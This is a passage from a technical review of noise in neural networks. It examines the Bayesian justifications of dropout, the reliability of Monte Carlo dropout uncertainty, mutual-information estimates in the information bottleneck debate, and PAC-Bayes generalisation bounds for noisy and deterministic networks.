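The second objection concerns q itself. Dropout on an activation multiplies its whole row of outgoing weights by the same r. If the row is (3, 4), every sampled row is (3r, 4r), so all the samples lie on one line through the origin. A prior with a density over the plane gives that line zero probability, while q gives it probability 1. The KL divergence compares the two densities at the same point, which is impossible here. Hron and colleagues call the divergence infinite in the workshop paper and undefined in the later one, and training cannot minimise it in either case.

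Giving each weight its own noise avoids this problem, but that is a different method from dropout on activations. Another option is to treat only the factors r as random and all the network's weights θ as ordinary parameters. Inference about r can then be valid with a proper prior. But nothing in the objective directly regularises θ, so Hron and colleagues warn of overfitting.

The same objection applies to Gal and Ghahramani's 2016 account of ordinary dropout. Their q places each row of weights either at zero or at θ. Their prior is a proper Gaussian, so the first objection does not arise, but it gives zero probability to any single point, including the two where q puts its mass. They proposed replacing each point with a very narrow Gaussian. Gal also proposed rounding both distributions to a grid.

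### Quasi-KL

Hron and colleagues show how to make these two repairs rigorous. As the narrow Gaussians shrink, the KL divergence grows without limit, but the growing part is the same for every θ. Subtracting it leaves a finite quantity, the quasi-KL divergence:

QKL = E_q[ln q(w) − ln p(w)]

Here q(w) is measured only on the points or the line that q occupies, and p(w) is the ordinary prior density. The grid gives the same limit. For ordinary dropout with a drop rate of 0.5 and the prior N(0, s²I), the result is |θ|²/(4s²) plus a constant, which is weight decay. Ordinary dropout with weight decay therefore minimises a well-defined objective.

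The repair is weaker than the original claim because the quasi-KL divergence, unlike the KL divergence, can be negative, and the objective built on it does not bound the evidence. Hron and colleagues suggest that this is why practitioners have to choose the width of the prior using held-out data. They leave open whether minimising the quasi-KL divergence gives a good approximation to the posterior in general. In one case they can solve, minimising it approximates a Gaussian by another confined to the directions of greatest variance, which is sensible.

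For Gaussian dropout the repair also gives the wrong penalty. With the same Gaussian prior, a row of weights θ contributes

(1 + α)|θ|²/(2s²) − ln|θ|

plus a constant. The logarithm pushes the row away from zero, and Gaussian dropout contains no such term.

### The hierarchical prior

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Bayesian Dropout with a Hierarchical Prior*, replace the log-uniform prior. They draw each weight from N(0, γ), with a separate variance γ for every weight, and draw γ from a uniform distribution over a wide finite range. This two-level prior is proper. They then choose the single value of γ that minimises the KL term, which is γ = (1 + α)θ². Substituting it gives a penalty of

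½ ln(1 + 1/α)

This does not depend on θ, so training with fixed α is again Gaussian dropout. Liu and colleagues conclude that it has a full Bayesian justification.

That conclusion is too strong. With α = 1, a weight of 0.1 gets a prior variance of 0.02 and a weight of 10 gets one of 200. Because the prior is fitted to each weight during training, it cannot favour weights of any particular size. Choosing a prior from the data like this is called empirical Bayes, and Molchanov and colleagues had given its risk of overfitting as a reason to avoid it. *Bayesian Sparsification Methods for Deep Complex-valued Networks* (2020) describes a similar 2018 variant, which also learns the variance of a Gaussian prior for each weight.

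The second objection also applies again when γ has a single value, because a distribution concentrated on one value has no finite KL divergence from a uniform distribution over a range. But Liu and colleagues give the divergence as the logarithm of the range's length, which is the quasi-KL value.

### Does it still lower test error?

Liu and colleagues compared the methods on three image datasets. The table gives test errors for the largest network they tried on each.

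| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 1.71% | 47.56% | 22.01% |
| Gaussian noise, fixed α | 1.62% | 42.79% | 20.22% |
| Learned α, log-uniform prior | 1.63% | 42.60% | 19.74% |
| Learned α, hierarchical prior | 1.45% | 38.52% | 17.46% |

Gaussian noise helped on all three, however it was derived. Learning α under the log-uniform prior added little, a less favourable result than Kingma and colleagues reported. The hierarchical prior did best, but Liu and colleagues do not report how much the results varied over repeated runs. Their CIFAR-10 networks were also weak compared with those of Srivastava and colleagues, which had reached 12.5% error with Gaussian dropout.

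Liu and colleagues credit the improvement to having a proper prior. The training penalties suggest another explanation. With both penalties set to zero for infinite α, they compare as follows:

| α | Log-uniform prior | Hierarchical prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.72 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The hierarchical penalty has much the same shape but is weaker for weights with little noise. Kingma and colleagues also got better results with a weaker penalty, so the gain may be unrelated to whether the prior is proper.

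### Can the uncertainty estimates be trusted?

Monte Carlo dropout keeps the noise on at test time and uses the spread of repeated predictions as a measure of uncertainty. Most tests of this method use ordinary dropout, so they provide only indirect evidence about Gaussian dropout.

One weakness of a fixed rate is that q does not narrow as the data grow, because its standard deviation for each weight is √α|θ|. Suppose a regression has one weight, every input is 1, and both the label noise and the prior have variance 1. The exact posterior for the weight has a standard deviation of 0.10 after 100 examples and 0.01 after 10,000. If the fitted weight is 2 and α = 0.25, Gaussian dropout gives a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. In a linear model with several inputs, the prediction at x has variance αΣθᵢ²xᵢ², whether or not the training data contained anything similar to x.

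Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, found this behaviour in small non-linear networks. They fitted a one-dimensional curve to 15, 50 or 150 training points with a gap in the middle. They compared ordinary dropout with two Bayesian methods: a Gaussian process, which puts a distribution directly on functions, and a network whose weights they sampled from the posterior. Both Bayesian methods became less certain in the gap and beyond the ends of the data, but the spread of dropout's predictions stayed nearly constant. On a two-dimensional task, it also stayed constant across a hole in the data, where the network's errors were large.

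Combining networks trained from different random starts gave a more realistic spread, and leaving out dropout brought the shape even closer to that of the Bayesian methods. The differences between networks therefore carried information that the dropout noise did not. These are toy problems with a drop rate of 0.15, and Djupskås and colleagues say that further experiments are needed before rejecting the method. Running the network more often is unlikely to help, since *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) reports no significant difference between 50, 200 and 500 passes in tests on binary classifiers.

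*Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (Le Folgoc, Baltatzis et al., 2021) had already compared dropout with an exact posterior, in a model with ten weights. Dropout can produce only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 settings of these weights, and none was the true one. Its KL divergence from the exact posterior was infinite, compared with 3.19 for independent Gaussians and 0.84 for correlated Gaussians. Dropout also sets each weight to either zero or its fitted value, so the spread of the settings comes from the dropout procedure and not from what the data leave uncertain. This is a more serious problem than the infinite divergence, because 1,024 settings could still give good predictions if they were spread sensibly.

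A common alternative is the deep ensemble, which trains several networks from different random starts and compares their predictions. *VOLTA* (2026) describes earlier work in which ensembles significantly outperformed Monte Carlo dropout on inputs unlike the training data.

Chavare (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates*, reports an exception. A network learned from 85 simulated crashes to predict how a car's bumper beam deforms. It used ordinary dropout with learned rates, which started at 0.10 and ended between 0.08 and 0.14. On five new simulations, the true movement of the tracked point stayed within two standard deviations of the prediction at every time step, while an ensemble of ten networks was overconfident.

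A well-calibrated Gaussian band of that width would contain about 95% of the values, so the dropout band was, if anything, slightly too wide. The 505 time steps come from only five curves, and neighbouring steps are closely related. All the simulations used the same beam with different steel thicknesses, so this does not test the band on unfamiliar inputs. Dropout can evidently give useful error bars on a particular task, but one has to check them against held-out data from that task.

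### Gaussian priors on activations

A September 2026 proposal puts the prior somewhere else. Kuhn and Heusinger-Heß (2026), in *Gaussian Neural Networks*, assume that each hidden activation a is a noisy signal with mean μ and variance v. The network learns both, and v can change with the input. An inner loss penalises surprising activations:

½ Σ [(μ − a)²/v + ln v]

Training rescales this term to keep it in a fixed proportion to the ordinary loss, then adds the two. The method injects no noise during training. To estimate uncertainty, it adds noise with the learned variance to the activations at test time.

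Kuhn and Heusinger-Heß tested fully connected networks on ten datasets with five random seeds each. The version with only three extra numbers per hidden unit beat a plain network on nine datasets and tied on the tenth. Many of the gains were within the spread, such as 27.8 ± 0.3% accuracy on CIFAR-100 against 27.6 ± 0.4% for the plain network. The clearest gain was in predicting the release year of songs, where the average error fell from 7.03 ± 0.06 to 6.16 ± 0.03 years.

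On four of the five regression tasks, the new method scored better for uncertainty than a network that predicts its own error variance. It scored much worse on the fifth, estimating age from photographs. Classification results were inconsistent. On images of clothing, for example, the new method's uncertainty was a poorer guide to which predictions were wrong.

This approach avoids the log-uniform prior and the singular q only by not computing a posterior over the weights. The network learns its "priors" from the same data as everything else, and the rescaling changes the strength of the penalty during training. Because Kuhn and Heusinger-Heß keep v above 0.5 for stability, a network can also lower the inner loss merely by rescaling its layers to shrink the activations.

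## How well does a noisy network stand in for a deterministic one?

A network with a little internal noise can closely match a deterministic network in accuracy and in how it groups its inputs. It is a much poorer guide to quantities that depend on the noise itself, including mutual information, which is the main reason for studying such networks.

### The gap in the output

Suppose a network f receives an input x plus Gaussian noise ε of variance σ². The Taylor expansion behind Bishop's penalty also gives the average output:

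E f(x + ε) ≈ f(x) + ½σ² Σᵢ ∂²f/∂xᵢ²

Adding zero-mean Gaussian noise to the input of a linear function doesn't change its average output. It does change the average output of a curved function such as tanh, which rises from −1 to 1 in an S shape. At x = 1, tanh has the value 0.762 and a second derivative of −0.640, and noise with standard deviation σ = 0.1 lowers its average output by about 0.003. Halving σ cuts this difference to about a quarter.

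A ReLU has no second derivative at zero, so the formula fails there. If the pre-activation is exactly zero, the clean output is 0 and the average noisy output is

E max(0, ε) = σ/√(2π)

or about 0.04 for σ = 0.1. This gap is first order in σ, so halving the noise only halves it. It fades quickly away from the kink, falling to 0.0008 at a pre-activation of 0.2. Max-pooling, which keeps the largest of several neighbouring values, has kinks too. If four values are equal, independent noise on each raises the average of their maximum by 1.03σ.

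A single noisy run also typically differs from the average by roughly σ times the slope, which is 0.042 in the tanh example. Averaging many runs removes this scatter but not the gap. In a deep network, noise accumulates through the layers, and later layers can enlarge or cancel these shifts.

Dropping the noise at test time therefore only approximates the average noisy network. The approximation can be poor if training has adapted the weights to the shifts, as in Eckstein and Srinivasan's recurrent networks, which often performed best with their training noise left on. The formulas also compare the same weights with and without noise, so they don't show how far training with noise moves the weights from those ordinary training would find.

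### Why mutual information needs noise

The mutual information between an input X and a layer's activations T is

I(X; T) = H(X) − H(X|T)

Here H(X) is the entropy of the input, a measure of uncertainty, and H(X|T) is the uncertainty that remains once T is known. For n equally likely inputs, H(X) is ln n nats. The mutual information is then ln n if the activations determine the input exactly, and zero if they are independent of it.

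In a deterministic tanh network with almost any weights, different inputs give different activations, even if the differences are minute, so the activations identify the input exactly. For a dataset of 4,096 inputs, the mutual information between the input and each layer's activations is therefore ln 4,096 ≈ 8.32 nats throughout training. For continuous inputs it is infinite, because exact activations can distinguish infinitely many inputs. Mutual information therefore cannot be used to track learning in either case. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, report similar problems for ReLU networks.

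Noise makes the mutual information finite by limiting how precisely the activations can distinguish inputs. Two inputs become practically indistinguishable when their activations differ by much less than σ. The weights determine how far apart the activations are, so the mutual information now depends on the weights.

### The information bottleneck dispute

Interest in this quantity comes from the information bottleneck, a principle from 1999. Under this principle, a good representation T should have as little mutual information with the input as possible while keeping a required amount of information about the label.

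In 2017, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued that deep networks follow this principle without being explicitly trained to. They trained a small tanh network to sort 4,096 inputs into two classes. Shwartz-Ziv's 2021 thesis, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, reports that training has a fast phase that reduces the error, then a slow phase that compresses the representation, in which the measured information about the input falls. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby proposed that this compression explains why deep networks predict new data well.

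Saxe and colleagues challenged this in 2018 with experiments that Goldfeld and Polyanskiy review. When they replaced tanh with ReLU, the network performed about as well but did not compress. A tanh network trained on 30% of the data overfitted badly but still compressed. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had attributed compression to the randomness of mini-batches, but training on the whole dataset at every step made no noticeable difference.

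Both groups had mainly measured information by sorting each activation into bins and treating all values in a bin as the same. But the true mutual information in the tanh network was fixed at 8.32 nats, so it could not have fallen. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2019) repeated the measurement with different bin sizes in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* and got very different curves. With the smallest bins, the estimate stayed near 8.3 nats for almost all of training.

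### A network with built-in noise

Goldfeld and colleagues replaced the bins with a noisy network that had to meet three requirements:

- The randomness must be part of how the network operates, so that the mutual information reflects what the network has learned.
- The noise must act equally in all directions, as equal-sized bins do, so that the results can be compared with the earlier measurements.
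- The noisy network must closely resemble the networks that people train in practice.

The noisy network adds independent Gaussian noise of variance σ² to every hidden layer after the activation function, but not to the output layer. Each layer receives only the noisy values from the layer below, so it cannot contain more information about the input than that layer does, although binned estimates of the information may exceed this limit.

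To estimate the mutual information, they write it as

I(X; T) = h(T) − average over x of h(T|X = x)

where h is the entropy of a continuous quantity. The estimate has four steps:

1. Pass each input through the noisy network and record the layer's value just before its own noise arrives.
2. Place a Gaussian of variance σ² on every recorded value. The entropy of this mixture estimates h(T).
3. Pass a single input through the network many times with fresh noise, and estimate h(T|X = x) in the same way. Repeat this for every input.
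4. Subtract the average of the entropies in step 3 from the entropy in step 2.

The entropy of a Gaussian mixture has no simple formula, so they estimate it by drawing random points from the mixture and averaging the negative logarithm of its density at those points.

### Are the trained networks alike?

Goldfeld and colleagues tested the third requirement by training four-layer convolutional networks on MNIST, using eight random seeds for each noise level. The validation set had 10,000 images.

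| Training method | Validation errors |
|---|---|
| No noise | 50 ± 4.6 |
| Noise, σ = 0.05 | 50 ± 5.0 |
| Noise, σ = 0.1 | 51 ± 6.9 |
| Noise, σ = 0.2 | 86 ± 9.8 |
| Noise, σ = 0.5 | 2,200 ± 520 |
| Dropout, rate 0.2 | 39 ± 3.9 |

Noise up to 0.1 made no measurable difference, although with eight seeds an effect of about six errors could have gone unnoticed. The networks also represented images similarly, as measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of activations point in the same direction and averages about 0 when they are unrelated. For small noise and for dropout, similarity to the noise-free network was far above the level for unrelated representations. It was lower in the second and third layers and fell as the noise increased. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy conclude that noisy tanh networks are a "reasonable proxy" for deterministic ones when σ is around 0.01.

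The evidence is narrower than that conclusion, because Goldfeld and colleagues switched off the noise before counting errors and comparing representations. Their results show that training with a little noise produces a deterministic network similar to one trained without noise. They leave open how closely a trained network's behaviour with the noise on matches its behaviour with it off, which is what matters for mutual information.

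Switching off the noise at test time may also have caused some of the 2,200 errors at σ = 0.5. These networks add noise to activations that tanh keeps between −1 and 1, just before max-pooling. Because max-pooling keeps the largest values, the noise can raise the average output by about 0.5. This shift disappears at test time, but batch normalisation normally still uses averages collected during noisy training.

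Each noisy network also started from the same weights as its noise-free counterpart and saw the training examples in the same order, which is a sensible way to isolate the effect of noise. The high similarity means that small noise did not push training far from its usual path, but it does not imply that any two trained networks would match.

### Four inputs and one neuron

Goldfeld and colleagues explain what the mutual information measures with a single tanh neuron. It has four equally likely inputs, −3, −1, 1 and 3, and noise with σ = 0.01. The target output is 1 for the input 3 and −1 for the others. During training the weight w grows from zero, and the bias settles at about −2.3w, which places the boundary between 1 and 3. Using that bias throughout, the mutual information changes as follows:

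| Weight w | Clean outputs for −3, −1, 1 and 3 | Distinguishable groups | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.4 | −0.972, −0.867, −0.478, 0.273 | 4 | 1.39 |
| 1 | −1.000, −0.997, −0.862, 0.604 | 3 | 1.04 |
| 4 | −1.000, −1.000, −1.000, 0.993 | 2 | 0.56 |

At w = 0.4, neighbouring outputs are at least ten standard deviations of the noise apart. All four inputs are distinguishable, and the neuron carries ln 4 = 1.39 nats. As w grows, the flat end of the tanh curve squeezes three of the outputs together. Once they merge, an observer can only tell whether the input was 3. That answer has probabilities ¼ and ¾, so the mutual information is

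−¼ ln ¼ − ¾ ln ¾ = 0.56

Without noise, the mutual information would be 1.39 nats for every nonzero weight, because the three merged outputs still differ by tiny amounts.

### Compression as clustering

The same thing happened in a noisy version of Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's network, with σ = 0.005. In the fifth hidden layer, mutual information rose for about 28 epochs while the activations spread out. Around epoch 80, inputs of the same class began to cluster, and the mutual information fell. Goldfeld and colleagues then added a regulariser that kept the weight matrices close to orthonormal, which stopped most units from reaching the flat ends of tanh. The tight clusters and the compression both disappeared.

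Compression can also occur without saturation. A version with no activation function clustered its inputs and lost information because its layers projected them into fewer dimensions. With ReLU, the network showed almost no compression, because some inputs gathered at zero but others spread out along the positive axis, which offset the loss.

The entropy of the binned activations rose and fell with the mutual information of the noisy network. This entropy falls when activations cluster, because they then occupy fewer bins. Goldfeld and colleagues therefore concluded that the earlier experiments on deterministic networks had measured clustering rather than a loss of information.

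They also checked for clusters in the deterministic MNIST network trained with dropout. Binning whole layers was uninformative because, even with two bins per unit, nearly every image had its own pattern of bins, and the entropy stayed close to ln 10,000 = 9.21 nats. But after one epoch, activations in the two fully connected layers were clearly closer together for images of the same class than for images of different classes. This is the best evidence for the clustering explanation because it comes from the deterministic network itself rather than a noisy stand-in.

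The experiments also weaken the proposed link between compression and generalisation. The regularised network did not compress but reached 98% test accuracy, compared with 97% for the one that did. In the compressing network, the test loss started to rise at around epoch 3,200, while two layers were still compressing. A one-point difference on a small artificial task means little alone, but it agrees with the counterexamples from Saxe and colleagues. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) also finds that compression does not necessarily indicate better generalisation. The networks it studies need no added noise because their activations take only two values, which keeps the mutual information finite.

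### Different noise levels give different answers

The noise level sets the scale at which two activations count as different. In the one-neuron example, small noise makes the mutual information rise to 1.39 nats and then fall. With large enough noise, the outputs for −3, −1 and 1 are never distinguishable, so the mutual information only rises as the input 3 separates from the others. The same weights can therefore show compression at one noise level and none at another. Goldfeld and colleagues also observed this in the larger tanh network, where clusters still formed under stronger noise but the mutual information hardly fell.

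*A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) attributes the compression in tanh networks to injected randomness, but this is only part of the explanation. The noise or the bins set the resolution, and how the activations move during training determines which inputs merge at that resolution.

A deterministic network has no noise, so no positive σ is correct for approximating it. Goldfeld and colleagues suggest tuning σ for performance on held-out data, as one would tune a regulariser. In practice they sometimes chose a higher value because their estimator needs fewer samples when the noise is larger. This conflicts with keeping the noise small enough for the network to resemble a deterministic one.

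### The cost of wide layers

Goldfeld, Greenewald and Polyanskiy (2018), in *Estimating Differential Entropy under Gaussian Convolutions*, prove that any accurate estimator needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the layer's width. Larger noise slows this growth but never eliminates it. In their table of guaranteed errors, the bound rises from 0.0007 nats in one dimension to 0.87 nats in ten.

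Their estimator still converges much faster than general-purpose ones. In *Convergence of Smoothed Empirical Measures with Applications to Entropy Estimation*, Goldfeld, Greenewald and colleagues (2019) show that its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of samples. Halving the error takes four times as many samples, whatever the width. With the n^(−1/d) rate typical of other methods, it would take about 1,000 times as many in d = 10 dimensions. But the constant in front of 1/√n grows exponentially with the width.

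For noise of about 0.1, Goldfeld and colleagues calculate that avoiding bias takes at least 2^(0.99d) samples for a layer of width d between 12 and 10,000. This gives:

| Layer width | Minimum number of samples |
|---|---|
| 12 | 3,800 |
| 20 | 910,000 |
| 128 | 1.4 × 10³⁸ |

These figures are for the hardest possible distributions. The activations of a real network may be easier, but this is difficult to verify. In one experiment, the theory required 4 billion samples for an error of 0.8 nats. Goldfeld and colleagues used 4 million, after checking that adding more did not change the result, although they point out elsewhere in the paper that stable estimates can all share the same bias.

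The computation needed to estimate mutual information also limits the conclusions that the similarity test can support. Goldfeld and colleagues estimated mutual information in Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's network, whose widest hidden layer has 10 units, but tested the resemblance to deterministic training in the MNIST network, whose narrowest hidden layer has 128. The smaller network used less noise, which should make the resemblance closer, but they did not measure both mutual information and resemblance in the same network.

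### Noise added only for the measurement

An easier approach is to train a deterministic network and add noise only when measuring the information. Saxe and colleagues did this in some of their calculations. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy object that the measurement then applies to a noisy network that was never trained, with a noise level the researcher chose freely.

When noise is added to a deterministic network to measure mutual information, the result depends on the arbitrary scale of the activations. Suppose two equally likely inputs give a ReLU unit the activations 0 and 0.01, and the measurement adds Gaussian noise with σ = 0.01. The mutual information is about 0.11 nats. Multiplying the unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged, but the activations become 0 and 0.1. With the same noise, the mutual information rises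 to about 0.69 nats (ln 2).

If the noise is also present in training, the scale is no longer arbitrary, because amplifying the signal makes the noisy network's output more accurate. The mutual information then measures a real property of the noisy network, but not of the deterministic network with the same weights, whose function does not change with the scale. Training with noise therefore resolves Goldfeld and Polyanskiy's objection only for the noisy network.

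Strong noise can also make training find a worse representation. Tavakoli and Bose (2026), in *What Should an Information Bottleneck Encoder Learn?*, trained image networks without noise, froze them, and trained a small noisy module on top to limit the information that passed through. They compared these with networks trained with noise and an information penalty from the start. Averaged over four datasets and eight compression strengths, the frozen networks reached 65.6% accuracy and the others 57.3%. Most of the difference came from strong compression, where the networks trained with noise from the start collapsed. The information penalty may be as responsible as the noise, but the result is a reason not to assume that the resemblance found at small σ holds for heavily noisy networks.

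### Larger networks

Adilova, Petzka and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning*, tested the link between mutual information and clustering on a much larger scale, training about 500 models, including ResNet-18, DenseNet121 and a small transformer for text. Half of their experiments used Gaussian dropout with variances from 0.3 to 0.6, and the other half used additive noise whose variance the network learned for each input. They also proved that Gaussian dropout makes the mutual information finite for smooth activation functions such as tanh, extending an earlier result for ReLU.

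They measured how loose the clusters were by dividing the variance within classes by the squared distance between class centres. Lower mutual information tended to go with looser clusters, so it was not a sign of tight clustering. The rank correlation between mutual information and looseness was −0.75 on training data with learned noise and −0.46 with Gaussian dropout.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the clean activations within a class follow a Gaussian with standard deviation s, and the noise has standard deviation σ. In one dimension, the activations carry

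½ ln(1 + s²/σ²)

nats about which member of the class the input was. With s = σ = 0.1, this is 0.35 nats. Shrinking s to 0.01 lowers it to 0.005 nats, and so does raising σ to 1. But the variance of the noisy activations is 0.0101 in the first case and 1.01 in the second. Low mutual information can therefore come from tight clusters or from strong noise.

This is compatible with the earlier finding, since Goldfeld and colleagues held the noise fixed and followed one network through training, while Adilova and colleagues compared different networks after training. But noise strength cannot be the whole explanation, because the dropout experiments fixed the variance within each set-up and the correlation still changed sign between them, with −0.54 in one and 0.27 and 0.37 in two others. Adilova and colleagues suspect that differences in generalisation affect both quantities, but leave this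 to future work.

Their estimates for dropout also need caution. An input drawn from the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 has an entropy of ln 50,000 ≈ 10.8 nats, and its mutual information with any other variable cannot exceed that. The estimated mutual information was several orders of magnitude above ln c, where c is the number of classes, and ln c is about 2.3 for CIFAR-10's ten classes. Such values are possible only if the inputs come from a continuous distribution, whose fine detail is hard to infer from a finite dataset. The estimates therefore depend heavily on the assumed shape of the distributions. Adilova and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions depend on the estimators. They also did not train matching networks without noise, so their work does not test whether large noisy networks resemble deterministic ones.

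Research on large language models has mostly avoided the noisy stand-in. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) used a softer form of binning to study deterministic models. They compared the direction of each activation vector with a set of random directions, assigned it partly to each one, and calculated the entropy of the average assignment. In the 7- and 32-billion-parameter OLMo2 models, the estimated information about the output rose first, and then the information about the input fell. The 1-billion-parameter model did not compress in this way.

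Across 47 language models, the ratio of output information to input information had a correlation of 0.52 with benchmark scores. Conklin and colleagues say that their entropy values are useful for comparing models on the same data but do not estimate the true entropy. Goldfeld and colleagues' argument suggests that these values mainly reflect how the activations cluster. If so, the result would be compatible with *What do your logits know?* (2026), which notes that late layers of language models retain very rich information and that residual connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, tend to inhibit compression. Activations can form tighter clusters while the small differences within each cluster still identify the input.

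## Do guarantees proved for a noisy network hold for its noise-free version?

Guarantees proved for a noisy network do not automatically hold for its noise-free version. PAC-Bayes bounds give an upper limit on the test error of a network with noisy weights. Extending them to the noise-free network requires further assumptions and usually makes them much weaker. Randomised smoothing guarantees that small changes to an input will not change the prediction, but only for a classifier that averages over noise.

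### PAC-Bayes bounds

A PAC-Bayes bound ("probably approximately correct") uses a noisy network's training error to limit its error on new data. Let q be the distribution of the noisy weights, and let the prior be any distribution chosen without looking at the training data. García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, give the standard form. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n training examples,

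kl(training error ‖ true error) ≤ K,  K = (KL(q‖prior) + ln(2√n/δ)) / n

Both errors are averages over the noise, and kl(a‖b) is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities a and b. A simpler but often looser version is

true error ≤ training error + √(K/2)

For n = 60,000, a KL divergence of 5,000 nats and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is only 9.2 and K is 0.083. The simpler version bounds the true error at about 20 percentage points above the training error. If the training error is 3%, the bound is 23%, compared with 15% for the kl version.

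The KL term is small when the weights tolerate a lot of noise. If q and the prior are Gaussians with the same variance σ² for every weight and with means μ and μ₀, then

KL(q‖prior) = |μ − μ₀|² / (2σ²)

If |μ − μ₀| = 10, the KL term is the example's 5,000 nats when σ = 0.1. Doubling σ cuts the KL term to 1,250 nats and the gap to 0.10. With σ = 0.01, the KL term is 500,000 nats and the bound is vacuous because it exceeds 100%. But more noise also raises the training error, so the bound is tightest for networks that still fit the data under strong noise, as networks in flat minima do.

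Langford and Caruana computed such a bound in 2001 for networks with two hidden units. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for networks with many more weights than training examples. They trained networks on 55,000 MNIST images to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9. Starting from the trained weights, they adjusted every weight's mean and noise level to minimise the bound. This objective is similar in form to the variational one. They centred the prior on the random starting weights, which keeps |μ − μ₀| small.

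| Hidden layers | Test error before adding noise | Test error with noise | KL (nats) | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 600 units | 1.8% | 3.4% | 5,144 | 16.1% |
| Three of 600 units | 1.3% | 3.2% | 7,861 | 20.1% |
| Two of 1,200 units | 1.5% | 3.5% | 8,558 | 22.3% |
| One of 600 units, random labels | 50.8% | 50.3% | 201,131 | Vacuous |

The bounds are about five to six times the noisy networks' actual error, but they distinguish learning from memorisation. The network that memorised random labels needed precise weights, which made its KL term very large.

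PAC-Bayes bounds are still much looser than a test on held-out data, according to both García-Pérez and colleagues and *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways* (2026). García-Pérez and colleagues report non-vacuous bounds on CIFAR-10 with a prior that does not depend on the data. Training the prior on part of the data gives tighter bounds, but they avoided this because on CIFAR-10 the posterior q then hardly differs from the prior, and the method amounts to an ordinary train–test split. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) notes that PAC-Bayes bounds for the weights of large language models are often vacuous.

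### Why the noise-free network needs its own argument

A network can have a low average error over the noise but a high error at the mean weights. Suppose a classifier with one weight w outputs "yes" if w² > 0.0001, and the right answer is always "yes". If w is drawn from N(0, 1), the classifier is wrong 0.8% of the time, but with the noise off, w is 0 and the classifier is always wrong.

One way round this is to draw the noise once and keep the resulting weights. "Disintegrated" PAC-Bayes bounds apply to a single network drawn this way, but not to the network at the mean weights.

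Another approach is to take a majority vote over many noisy copies of the network. Leblanc and Germain (2025), in *A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization*, recover the classical result that the vote is wrong at most twice as often as the copies are on average, because it can fail only on examples where at least half the copies are wrong. A 16% error bound for the noisy network therefore becomes 32% for the vote. Their method gave bounds up to twice as tight as those of popular alternatives, but sometimes with lower accuracy.

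### Using the margin

Most bounds for the mean weights rely on margins. The margin on an example is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. If the margin is 2 and the noise changes every score by less than 1, the correct class still has the highest score, so both the noisy and noise-free networks predict it.

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, built a bound on this idea. They choose a margin γ, then make the noise small enough that, with probability at least ½, it moves every score by less than γ/4 on every possible input. Restricting q to such noise, they argue as follows:

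1. If the noise-free network misclassifies a new example, its noisy version has a margin below γ/2 there.
2. A PAC-Bayes bound limits how often the noisy version has a margin below γ/2 on new data, given how often it does on the training data.
3. If the noisy version has a margin below γ/2 on a training example, the noise-free network has a margin below γ there.

For the noise-free network, this gives

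true error ≤ fraction of training examples with margin below γ + 4√((KL + ln(6n/δ)) / (n − 1))

With the numbers from the first example, the last term is 1.16, compared with 0.20 for the noisy network. The larger constants alone make the bound vacuous.

The KL term also grows, because the noise must be harmless on every possible input. Neyshabur and colleagues assume that each layer may amplify a disturbance by its spectral norm, the most its weight matrix can stretch a vector of length 1. The noise they can allow therefore shrinks roughly as the product of these norms grows. For three layers of 100 units with spectral norms of 2, inputs of length at most 1 and a margin of 1, their formula gives σ ≈ 0.00007. If the squared weights sum to 300, the KL term is about 27 billion nats. They acknowledge that Dziugaite and Roy's bounds are much tighter. Researchers are still refining this type of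 bound, for example in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026).

### Noise fades in trained networks

Trained networks are far more stable than this worst case. In *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018) injected Gaussian noise into single layers of VGG-19, a 19-layer image network trained on CIFAR-10. The noise was 10% as large as the layer's normal input, and its relative size fell rapidly in later layers.

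This happens because Gaussian noise spreads evenly over all directions, while the signal lies mostly in the directions that the weights amplify. Suppose a matrix stretches one direction by 10 and leaves 99 others unchanged. If the signal lies along the stretched direction, noise that is 10% of the signal's size at the input is only 1.4% of its size at the output. Arora and colleagues also found that an AlexNet, another image network, was more stable when trained on correct labels than on random ones.

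They used this stability to compress the network. Their algorithm replaces each weight matrix with one that takes fewer numbers to describe. The resulting error behaves like Gaussian noise, so it also fades in later layers. If the compressed network has m numbers with r possible values each, and its scores on the training data stay within γ of the original's, its true error is at most

fraction of training examples on which the original's margin is below γ + O(√(m ln r / n))

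The bound is orders of magnitude tighter than earlier ones, but it is still vacuous for VGG-19. It assigns 23,000 effective parameters to a late layer with 2.4 million weights, but 3.5 million to an early layer with only 590,000 weights. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the early layer alone puts the square root in the bound far above 1.

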